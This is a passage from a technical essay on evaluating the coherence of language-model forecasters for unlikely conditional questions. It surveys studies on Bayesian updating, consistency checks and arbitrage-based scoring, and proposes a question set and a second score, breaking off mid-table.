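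Suppose an emergency has a probability of 0.02, and the Federal Reserve makes the cut in half of all emergencies and otherwise once in 10,000 cases. Shares fall 80% of the time in an emergency with a cut and 20% of the time after a cut without one. The probability of a cut is then about 0.0101, and in 99% of the cases with a cut there is an emergency. This gives two quite different answers:

- If someone observes the cut, the probability that shares fall is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.79.
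- If someone causes the cut whatever the state of the economy, an emergency is no more likely than before. The probability is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.21.

Only the *observational* answer, 0.79, has to satisfy the product rule. A forecaster that gives the *interventional* answer, 0.21, will look badly incoherent, although it may have answered a different question well. The ordinary comparison condition may not reveal that the forecaster answered the wrong question, because the Federal Reserve makes quarter-point cuts in many circumstances. Observing one is therefore weaker evidence about the economy, and the two answers are likely to be closer.

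Imagining that X had happened is different again. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did. But if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, probably no one else would have. In the first case we still accept that Kennedy was shot, while in the second we imagine history taking another course. "If unemployment were to reach 15%" might likewise lead a forecaster to imagine today's economy with one number changed. "Suppose it turns out that unemployment reaches 15%" is safer, especially with an added instruction to consider what would probably have led to it.

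A surprising answer can turn out to be correct when the possible causes of the condition are considered. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a severe pandemic was four times as likely as a banking crisis, given 15% unemployment. Suppose these are the only possible causes, and that with 15% unemployment shares end the year lower in 40% of pandemics and 90% of banking crises. Then the probability of a fall is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. A reader who pictures only a banking crisis would expect 0.9 and might wrongly mark 0.5 as an error.

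FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's forecasting tool, separates observational questions from interventional ones. For observational questions, about "what happens if the world turns out this way", the user enters a condition, and the tool returns one forecast for the world where the condition holds and another for the world where it doesn't. For interventional questions, about something the user controls, such as how much to fund a project, the guide recommends a separate function that forecasts the outcome of each choice under stated assumptions about the intervention.

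A researcher testing this tool would still need to ask some questions separately. The tool forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that separate answers would agree. It also returns the two conditional forecasts instead of the ordinary one, so checking the product rule would require asking for F(X) and F(X and Y) as well.

### Checking that the forecaster accepts the condition

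A forecaster may not suppose X when told to. It might ignore the condition and give its ordinary F(Y), or soften it and answer as if unemployment reached 8%. It might also multiply its answer by the probability of X and give something close to F(X and Y). FutureSearch advises users that if the two branches are nearly identical, the condition doesn't bear on the outcome. When the condition is very unlikely, the forecaster may instead have ignored it.

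The simplest way to test whether a forecaster has accepted a condition is to ask about something the condition guarantees. If unemployment reaches 15% in some month of 2027, it must also reach 10% that year. A forecaster told to suppose that it reaches 15% but gives a 60% probability that it reaches 10% hasn't accepted the condition, and there is little point in scoring its other answers.

Some evidence suggests that language models can confuse the improbable with the impossible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 *base models*, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. They compared the probabilities the models gave to pairs of sentences that differed in one word. In the hardest comparison, the possible sentence was odd and the impossible one used a word related to the topic. For example, a car got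 a parking ticket either from "the explorer" or from "the brake". No model did better than chance on these pairs, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

The result is only indirectly relevant to forecasting. The models weren't asked for forecasts, and the probability of a sentence depends on how people write as well as on what can happen. The impossible sentences also all described objects doing things that only living beings can do, which is very different from an implausible unemployment rate. Still, the models seem to have relied on which words belong together. A language model that scores conditions for relevance could make the same mistake, which is a reason to have a person check the extreme conditions.

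Conditional sentences can also contain hidden assumptions. "If Daniel drinks tea, he will make tea for his sister" assumes that Daniel has a sister. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people and four language models how likely such assumptions were to be true in 90 sentences. The models varied in how closely they matched the human ratings, and those that matched best often gave poor reasoning. The study varied how relevant the "if" part was to the hidden assumption, but not how likely the "if" part was, so it doesn't show whether unlikely conditions make these judgments harder.

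Outcomes are probably best written without assuming anything that the condition doesn't state. For example, "If unemployment reaches 15%, will Congress extend its emergency benefits?" assumes that emergency benefits will already exist. A model might accept that assumption in one session but not in another. Asking "Will Congress pass a law that pays unemployment benefits for more than 26 weeks?" avoids the problem.

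### "Suppose X" and "X has just been reported"

A researcher can tell the forecaster that X has happened instead of asking it to suppose X. A coherent forecaster should give the same answer both ways if the report is certainly true and reveals nothing except X. In practice, reports often leave some doubt about whether X happened and also reveal other information.

Doubt about a report matters much more when X is unlikely. Suppose X is 15% unemployment, and a news source always reports it when it happens but also reports it by mistake in one of every 100 years when it doesn't. If X has a prior probability of 1%, the report raises it only to about 50%. With F(Y given X) at 0.9 and F(Y given not X) at 0.3, the right probability for Y after the report is about 0.60. If X had started at 50%, it would be 0.89, almost the same as the 0.9 given X. Question writers should therefore specify that the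 figure is official and confirmed.

A report also gives the date of the event. A forecaster that learns in March that unemployment hit 15% in February knows that shares have most of the year to recover. It couldn't assume this if the condition were only that unemployment hits 15% "at some point in 2027". A forecaster that uses search tools to look for the report will also find that it doesn't exist. The researcher can avoid this by switching off live search and giving every session the same set of news articles.

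Most research on how language models update has used evidence presented as fact. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, came closest to real forecasting. They collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a relevant news story, then compared how the story changed a model's forecast with how the human forecast moved. The models' changes were usually too small. The researchers also classed each change as up, down or unchanged. The changes in the models' stated probabilities matched those in the human forecasts in only 22% to 35% of cases, while random guessing would give 33%. Asking the models directly whether the forecast should go up, go down or stay the same raised the best result to 49%.

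Part of that weakness may come from the method. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to record small changes. They were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so they are a poor guide to current forecasters.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared the size of models' updates with the size that Bayes' rule requires. For example, they measured how much the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" raised the probability that a model would name Jane Austen as its favourite author rather than William Shakespeare. They calculated the correct change from the probabilities the same model gave to that sentence after each author's name. The base models, which had up to about 15 billion parameters, usually moved in the right direction but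 not far enough. On the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), they moved about 0.3 to 0.5 for each unit that Bayes' rule required, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by ten would have multiplied them by only two or three.

The shortfall was larger when the evidence was less likely. If the same held for forecasts, the shortfall would be larger for questions with extreme conditions. But a sentence can be unlikely because of its wording even when it describes something common, so we can't tell from this study whether a forecaster has trouble with rare events or with rare phrases.

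Larger models can have the opposite problem. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models 100 flips of a biased coin and asked for the probability of heads along the way. Small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

In another task, the models saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then predicted how that user would rate another film. Larger models inferred the type better, but their rating predictions were generally further from the correct probabilities. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the average error for the type fell from 61 to 45 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the error for the rating rose from 28 to 53. Some error was unavoidable because the models had only the average ratings for each type, while the correct answers used the full distributions.

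The researchers also tried naming the type that the model considered most likely before asking for the rating, which is close to asking a conditional question. This helped some models, but modestly and unevenly. So a forecaster can identify its situation fairly well and still misjudge what follows from it. Because the model already considered the named type likely, the result is not direct evidence about unlikely conditions.

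A forecaster's probabilities can also shift without new evidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicted how that belief would change during reasoning. Under Bayes' rule it shouldn't, since a forecaster that expects to end up at 80% should already be at 80%. In 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, a higher starting belief predicted a more upward change. On forecasting questions, the average slope was 0.037 per reasoning step, so a forecast that started at 80% would move about 2 percentage points further up at each step than one that started at 20%. The test measures drift during reasoning and doesn't measure how the model responds to news. With this drift, two answers may differ because one involved more steps, which is a reason to give the forecaster the same instructions and the same room to reason on every question.

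The newest of these studies, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), is much more encouraging. Models had to identify a protein from up to six experiments in a fictional world with eight protein classes. The prompt stated every probability needed to apply Bayes' rule. Models that answered immediately ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would. When the models could reason first, their answers were almost exactly right. A harder version required a simulation, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of one. With a programming tool, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

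These results make it unlikely that current forecasters would fail because they can't do the arithmetic. But to answer a question about 15% unemployment, a forecaster must also supply the probabilities itself. Filbry and colleagues came closest to testing this with the game of 20 Questions, in which the models themselves judged how likely each animal was to fit each answer. The best model with reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B, was mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test in which the evidence was an event the model had thought very unlikely.

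### Direct and implied conditionals

The product rule needs both a direct and an implied conditional, and the way a researcher gets each one can affect the result.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) compared direct and implied conditionals in 12 open models without asking the models for probabilities. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. For the direct version, they applied a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P". For the implied version, they applied it to "x and P" and derived the conditional from the result. They used each version separately to measure how well a model's beliefs held up when combined with other statements.

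The two versions ranked beliefs similarly, but the scores from the implied version were bunched near the maximum. Some of that difference comes from the definitions, since the direct version counted "neither" against a belief and the implied version left it out. "x and P" and "P and x" also got different probabilities although they mean the same thing, so a researcher should ask joint questions in both orders.

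The study is less informative about unlikely conditions. It used only conditions that the model didn't regard as false, which leaves out most extreme ones. It also dropped pairs whose denominator was practically zero. These were only 0.026% of pairs, but dropping such pairs would be a serious mistake in a test of extreme conditions, which is meant to examine small denominators.

Also asking for F(X and not Y) provides a check on the implied conditional. F(X and Y) and F(X and not Y) should add up to F(X), so dividing F(X and Y) by their sum, instead of by the stated F(X), gives a second estimate of the conditional. If the two estimates disagree, at least one of the three small probabilities is wrong.

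### Rounding

Rounding can cause large relative errors in small probabilities. If a forecaster answers in whole percentages, 1% can mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. When F(X) and F(X and Y) are both 1%, the unrounded ratio F(X and Y)/F(X) could be anywhere from 0.33 to 3, or from 0.33 to 1 if the forecaster is coherent. The table shows how much precision is necessary when the true conditional is 0.9.

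| Answers given to | F(X) | F(X and Y) | Possible implied conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages, ordinary condition | 50% | 45% | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Whole percentages, rare condition | 1% | 1% | 0.33 to 3 |
| One decimal place, rare condition | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Two decimal places, rare condition | 1.00% | 0.90% | 0.89 to 0.91 |

In the unemployment example, the joint probability would round to 0%, which is compatible with any conditional probability, so rounding would hide the ninefold mismatch. Rounding could also make a forecaster look worse on rare conditions than on ordinary ones even if its unrounded estimates were equally good for both.

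Asking again in another format, such as "1 in how many?" or "in how many of 100,000 such years?", helps to get more precise answers. Asking for more decimal places may not be enough, because a forecaster can write "1.00%" without having considered whether 0.80% would be better. If nearly all the answers are round numbers such as 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the researcher should treat each as a range and count a mismatch only if no values within the ranges would make the answers consistent.

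With open models, a researcher can read the probability that the model gives to a "yes" or "no" answer instead of asking it to state a number. This avoids rounding but isn't clearly more reliable. Yuan and colleagues found that neither stated confidence nor a measure based on the model's internal probabilities was consistently better. Samanta and colleagues used answer probabilities from multiple-choice questions and had to rotate the options because models favour certain positions.

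### A complete question set

For the running example, every prompt should include the same definitions, date and news articles:

- Rare condition (X): the first official figure for US unemployment is 15.0% or higher for at least one month of 2027.
- Ordinary condition (W): the first official figure for US unemployment is higher for December 2027 than for December 2026.
- Outcome (Y): the S&P 500 closes lower on the last trading day of 2027 than on the last trading day of 2026.

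The researcher asks each question in the table once with X as the condition and once with W. Each prompt goes in a separate session, because models can make their answers agree when given the questions together. In every prompt, the researcher asks for a percentage with three decimal places.

| Question | Use |
|---|---|
| What is the probability that [condition]? | Confirms that X is rare and W is not, and supplies the denominator |
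| What is the probability that [condition] and [outcome]? | Product rule; half the sessions put the outcome first |
| What is the probability that [condition] and not [outcome]? | Second estimate of the implied conditional |
| Suppose it turns out that [condition]. Considering what would probably have led to this, what is the probability that [outcome]? | Direct conditional |
| The same, for not [outcome] | Should add up to 100% with the direct conditional |
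| The same, for a fall of more than 20% in the S&P 500 over 2027 | Can't exceed the direct conditional |
| The same, for something the condition guarantees: unemployment of at least 10% in some month (for X), or no lower in December 2027 than a year earlier (for W) | Should be 100% if the forecaster accepts the condition |
| It is January 2028. Confirmed official figures show that [condition], and you have no other news from 2027. What is the probability that [outcome]? | Should equal the direct conditional |
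| Suppose the government deliberately causes [condition], in an economy that is otherwise as you expect. What is the probability that [outcome]? | May differ from the direct conditional; shows whether the forecaster separates observing from causing |

That makes 18 questions. One more question, for F(Y) with no condition, tests whether the forecaster ignores X. The Bayes check with a pandemic and a banking crisis adds six, for a total of 25 before any rewording.

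The extra joint question, about X without Y, can help locate the error that the original three answers left open. The invented forecaster gave 0.01 for X, 0.9 for Y given X and 0.001 for X and Y together. Suppose it gives 0.0001 for X without Y. The two joint answers then imply a conditional of 0.91, close to the direct answer, but add up to only 0.0011, so the stated 0.01 for X disagrees with the other answers. If it gives 0.009 instead, the joint answers add up to exactly 0.01 but imply a conditional of 0.1, so the direct answer of 0.9 disagrees with the others. In that case, the forecaster rates Y as much more likely when told to suppose the slump than its ordinary probabilities imply.

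## Scoring inconsistency as a guaranteed betting profit

The guaranteed betting profit is the best-developed measure of how badly a forecaster's answers to related questions disagree. It shrinks as the condition becomes less likely, so researchers need a second score.

### Judging answers without knowing the truth

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to evaluate a model whose answers people can't verify, either because it is better than any human or because nobody knows the truth yet. The method is to look for sets of answers that can't all be right. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of surviving the group stage.

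Researchers first looked for such inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning. Yet in about 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. An algorithm that searched for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. A researcher who finds few inconsistencies in a forecaster with randomly chosen conditions might therefore still find many by searching for difficult ones.

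Fluri and colleagues then gave 380 forecasting questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2. GPT-4 did much better on simple checks. Strong violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% fell from 53% of pairs with GPT-3.5-turbo to 11% with GPT-4. Strong violations of Bayes' rule fell only from 69% to 59%. When the researchers repeated identical questions, they found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations seen with reworded questions.

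The Bayes check calculated the probability that A and B both happen in two ways and took the square root of the difference as its score. A strong violation was a score above 0.2, which required a difference of more than 4 percentage points. The two joint probabilities in the unemployment example, 0.009 and 0.001, would score only 0.09.

### Ten checks and a common unit

Paleka and colleagues presented *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The paper extended the approach to ten rules and replaced the separate scales with a single unit, the bettor's profit.

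The test started with 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, and 2,621 that a language model wrote from news articles. All resolved in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended. Questions based on an article usually have the answer "yes", so the model also wrote variants about other people, places or companies. GPT-4o then combined the questions into sets, such as A, B given A, and both A and B. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets, 500 for each rule, and received each question in a separate query. The method doesn't require outcomes, so a further 3,000 sets concern events up to 2028.

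A bookmaker with fixed prices could lose an unlimited amount, because a bettor could repeat the winning trades forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a *logarithmic market maker*, which raises its price as people buy and lowers it as they sell. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to q receives ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss. The forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices, and the score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

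Suppose one of two rival parties must win an election, and a forecaster gives the first 50% and the second 60%. The second answer implies 40% for the first party. The bettor's best plan is to move the prices to 44.9% for the first party and 55.1% for the second:

- If the first party wins, the bettor loses 10.6 cents in its market and gains 11.7 cents in its rival's.
- If the second party wins, the bettor gains 9.6 cents in the first party's market and loses 8.6 cents in the second's.

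The profit is about one cent either way. Paleka and colleagues chose this as their threshold, so a set of answers fails if it earns the bettor $0.01 or more. The threshold is a matter of judgement, and they wanted to tolerate the small differences that any forecaster shows between runs.

The same difference in percentage points produces a higher score when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If a forecaster gives 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite, the total is also ten points short of 100%, but the score is 0.057 instead of 0.010. The first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, but the second puts that chance at only 1%.

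They also developed a *frequentist* score, which tests whether chance could explain a mismatch. The test is based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event happens. Even with a perfect simulator, each of its answers would have some random error. The score divides the mismatch by the size of that error, and a set of answers fails if the mismatch exceeds 2.58 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time. On the scale that Paleka and colleagues report, this limit is 0.129. The number of simulations only sets how strict the test is and doesn't estimate how noisy any real forecaster is.

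### What the 2024 models showed

The table gives the ten rules, how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each one on the profit measure, and how strongly violations correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The first figure in each cell is for questions from forecasting platforms, and the second is for questions from news articles.

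| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, F(A) is at most F(B) | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And-or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| And | F(A and B) is at most F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
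| Or | F(A or B) is at least F(A) and F(B), and at most their sum | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B and not A) | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Product rule | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Chain rule | F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Total probability | F(A) is the average of F(A given B) and F(A given not B), weighted by F(B) and F(not B) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

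These models are about two years old, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The correlations are more useful because they suggest which rules might help rank forecasters before outcomes are known. The product rule and the chain rule, which both involve conditional questions, had the strongest correlations.

However, part of the correlation may only reflect general ability. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and got 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The correlations for the product rule were clearly higher than these, but those for the ten rules combined were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49.

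The researchers list only 15 forecasters, some of which are the same model with and without written reasoning, and they excluded any that did worse than answering 50% to everything. With 14 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval around the negation correlation of −0.36 would run from about −0.75 to 0.2, so this correlation is weak evidence that inconsistency about opposites ever goes with better forecasts. The product rule's correlation of 0.92 would have an interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.97, which makes it much harder to attribute to chance.

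Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the product-rule score detects errors about unlikely conditions, because question sets with such conditions barely affect a forecaster's average score.

### A gross error that passes

For the product rule, Paleka and colleagues derive an exact formula for the profit. Write J for F(X) × F(Y given X), which is the joint probability that the first two answers imply, and K for the stated F(X and Y). Then

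guaranteed profit = −2 ln[√(J × K) + √((1 − J) × (1 − K))].

This is also their formula for scoring two wordings of the same question, with J and K as the two answers. The score therefore depends only on how far apart the two joint probabilities are, not separately on how far apart the two conditionals are.

In the unemployment example, J is 0.009 and K is 0.001, so the profit is 0.004. The forecaster passes, even though it stated a conditional probability of 0.9 and its other answers imply 0.1. The table shows both scores for the same contradiction with more and less likely conditions.

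| F(X) | J | K | Guaranteed profit (fails at 0.01) | Frequentist score (fails above 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

The profit measure passes this contradiction whenever F(X) is below about 2.5%, and it also passes some worse answers. Suppose the forecaster gives X a probability of 1% and Y given X a probability of 90%, but gives X and Y together a probability of 0. The profit is only 0.009. If it instead gives X and Y together 2%, twice its probability for X alone, the profit is 0.002. With the first two probabilities unchanged, it wouldn't fail until it gave X and Y together nearly 4%.

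As long as the joint answer doesn't exceed F(X), the profit is at most −ln(1 − F(X)), which it reaches when one conditional is 0 and the other is 1. For F(X) = 0.01, this maximum is 0.01005, just above the pass mark. If F(X) is below 0.00995, the maximum is below the pass mark, so the answers pass however much the two conditionals contradict each other.

This may seem to conflict with the measure's greater sensitivity near 0 and 1, which Paleka and colleagues mention as a feature. Both are true. Joint probabilities of 0.001 and 0.009 score about 63 times as much as probabilities of 0.500 and 0.508, although both pairs differ by 0.008. But the same error in the conditional changes the joint probability fifty times less when F(X) is 0.01 than when it is 0.5, and the extra sensitivity makes up for only part of that. For small F(X), the score is approximately

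F(X) × (√stated conditional − √implied conditional)²,

so halving the probability of the condition roughly halves the score.

The frequentist score misses the error because a condition with a 1% chance would happen only about four times in 400 simulated futures. That is too few to estimate a conditional probability well, so the test allows for a lot of error. The mismatch is 1.6 standard deviations, well below the limit of 2.58. The example would fail the test only with about 1,050 or more simulated futures.

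The unemployment error also looks small by Andrews and Sarkar's measure, which caps the bettor's total stake. They show that the guaranteed profit under this cap equals the smallest number d such that changing every answer by at most d would make the answers coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) traces this equivalence to work from 2002 and 2015. In the unemployment example, changing each of the three answers by 0.42 percentage points is enough, even though the stated conditional probability is 90% and the other two answers imply 10%. The probability of 15% unemployment falls to 0.58%, the conditional probability falls to 89.58%, and the joint probability rises to 0.52%.

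### A second score that assumes the condition

Researchers who test extreme conditional queries should report the guaranteed profit together with a score that treats X as having happened. A simple choice is the difference between the stated and implied conditionals in log-odds:

log-odds gap = |ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(i/(1 − i))|,

where s is the stated conditional and i is the implied one. In the unemployment example, the stated odds are 9 to 1 in favour of a fall in share prices and the implied odds are 9 to 1 against. They differ by a factor of 81, which is a gap of 4.4 at any F(X). By comparison, the two rival parties with 50% and 60% produce a gap of 0.4, so a researcher who wants a similar pass mark could start there.

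The gap is infinite when the joint answer is 0, because the implied conditional is then also 0. The gap can also be large when two answers are practically the same. Conditionals of 99% and 99.9% have a gap of 2.3, although few decisions would depend on the difference. Applying the market maker's formula to the two conditionals, with s and i in place of J and K, reduces both problems. The result is the profit a bettor could guarantee on Y if X had already happened. This profit is 1.02 for the unemployment example, and would be 2.3 if the joint answer there were 0. For 99% against 99.9%, it is 0.005.

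Neither score exists when the joint answer exceeds F(X), so the researcher should count such answers separately and not drop them.

Both scores are also sensitive to small errors in the joint answer. When F(X) is 0.01, raising the joint answer from 0.005 to 0.006 can create a gap of 0.4, so a researcher needs repeated answers before concluding that the forecaster is inconsistent.

### Evidence from newer models

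Filbry and colleagues provide a more recent test, published in October 2026. Besides their protein experiments, they took questions from the ForecastBench round of 21 June 2026 and checked three rules, with ten scenarios for each:

- An event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- Across six thresholds, such as Russia controlling at least 70%, 75% or 80% of Donbas, a stricter event can't be more likely than a looser one.
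- Two wordings of the same question must get the same probability.

The models tested were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, which reason before answering, and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B, which doesn't. When each question had its own chat, more than half the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a scenario were in one chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. So these two models can apply the rules when their earlier answers are in the chat, but people who ask related questions on different days don't get that benefit.

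The violation rates aren't comparable with those for o1-mini, because Filbry and colleagues counted any violation, however small. They argue that the size of a violation is meaningless, since a bettor at fixed prices can multiply any profit by raising the stakes. But counting this way treats minor and serious errors alike. Gemini gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and a 55% chance that anyone else would. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. With the logarithmic market maker, the first pair scores 0.0025 and passes, while the second scores 0.079 and clearly fails.

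Some question pairs are also imperfect. In one, the first question is whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and its supposed opposite is whether he will still hold the job on 1 January 2027. If he resigned, the answer to both would be no, so a coherent forecaster could give them probabilities that total less than 100%. Another pair equates courts "blocking" postal voting restrictions with "striking them down", although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. With only ten scenarios per rule, each faulty pair can change a violation rate by ten percentage points.

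Models with search tools still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with news search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. When it gave probabilities for an event and its opposite, the squared difference between their sum and 1 averaged 0.047, which is a typical error of about 22 percentage points. For lists of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the average was 0.224, or about 47 points.

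The market maker's profit on an event and its opposite is never less than this squared difference. GPT-5.1 would therefore average at least 0.047 on Paleka and colleagues' scale, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for o1-mini. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it doesn't suggest that the problem is solved in newer models. Neither of the 2026 studies included conditional questions, so neither tested the product rule on current forecasters.

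Newer work gives some support for using consistency to predict accuracy. FutureSearch reports that, among today's leading AI agents, the more consistent ones are also better forecasters. It argues that if each forecast is reasonable and they all fit together, any errors must fit together too, which is unlikely to happen by accident. This argument is weaker for unlikely conditions, where a forecaster could base every answer on the same familiar but wrong story.

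A low profit can also result from overconfidence. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters showed almost no incoherence, but it was almost certain about most items. A forecaster that is certain of one future is always coherent, so researchers should also report how many of a model's conditional answers are below 1% or above 99%.

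## Separating incoherence from noise and prompt effects

A single mismatch among a forecaster's three answers may be an accident, because its answers change between runs, between wordings of a question, and with the rest of the prompt. Small variations matter more when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster's answers centre on 1% for X and 0.5% for X and Y together, which implies a probability of 0.5 for Y given X. If each answer typically varies by a factor of 1.35 (0.3 in log-odds) from one session to the next, about a third of the implied conditional probabilities will fall below 0.33 or above 0.76, and about one in 20 will exceed 1, which is impossible.

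### How much answers vary

Forecasters usually give similar answers when asked the same ordinary question repeatedly. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports five runs of a forecasting system on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation across runs averaged about 0.04 and was below 0.10 for at least 94% of the questions. A spread of four percentage points matters little when the answer is 60%. But in the example above, where the condition has a 1% chance, the implied conditional probability is unreliable even with an assumed spread of only about 0.3 points.

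A model's forecasts can also look stable across repeats but be too noisy for a coherence test. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes a model that made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance came from differences between the responses, and about 4% from differences between the repeats. That much noise matters little when comparing one response with another. But a coherence test compares answers that ought to agree, so the differences between questions cancel out and the noise remains.

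Repeating an identical prompt also misses much of the variation in a model's probabilities. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. Reordering the options shifted Jev's probabilities about four times as much as repeating the same request.

Wording matters in the same way. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities missed a total of 1 by 0.064 on average. To find out how much of this was chance, the researchers asked everything twice. If s and s′ are the two answers about the label, and n and n′ the two answers about its opposite, then

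noise in one sum ≈ |(s − s′) + (n − n′)| / √2.

This averaged 0.013, so the mismatch was about five times what repetition alone would produce. Li and colleagues also described each label's opposite in a second way, by listing the other two labels. Jev's probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as the original mismatch. Repeating the prompts alone would not have revealed this difference. Li and colleagues accept that some of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording.

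Some changes that look like rewording also change the meaning. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models estimated the probability of a statement before and after reading one new sentence, which began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model setups, the first version moved the probability 2 to 9 percentage points further in the expected direction. Hearsay deserves less weight, so this difference isn't necessarily a mistake. A researcher who treated the two versions as equivalent could count a reasonable response as noise.

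Answers can also change when the content of a question stays the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that seven models' advice varied more between gain and loss descriptions of a choice than between repeated runs of one description. Earlier questions in the same session can also affect answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they had to state the likelihood of the evidence before or after their other estimates.

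### Persistent incoherence in seven models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) presents a test that separates noise caused by rewording from persistent incoherence. Potash designed it to find out whether current models already have the consistency that a proposed system called Scientist AI would get from special training.

The test applies the total probability rule to a cause that the model has to infer. In one item, three sources have reported on whether an invented textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt gives the sources' past records but doesn't state which kind each one is. In five separate calls, the model gives probabilities that the plant will close, that a source called the Vigoum Gazette is careful, that it is careless, and that the plant will close in each of those two cases. The correct answers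 fit together:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The *residual* is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer that its other four probabilities imply. If a model answers 0.36 directly but its other answers imply 0.307, the residual is 0.24.

All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. For 83 of the checks, Potash used three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a residual scatters around zero as the wording changes, the model is unstable, but if it stays away from zero in the same direction, its judgements really conflict.

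Averaging over three wordings removes only part of the noise. If the residual's variance across wordings is σ², the average of three still has a variance of σ²/3, which would make a perfectly coherent but noisy model look incoherent. Potash therefore subtracts it:

(persistent residual)² = average of (mean residual over the three wordings)² − σ²/3.

The table applies this to two invented forecasters with two checks each.

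| | Noisy forecaster | Incoherent forecaster |
|---|---|---|
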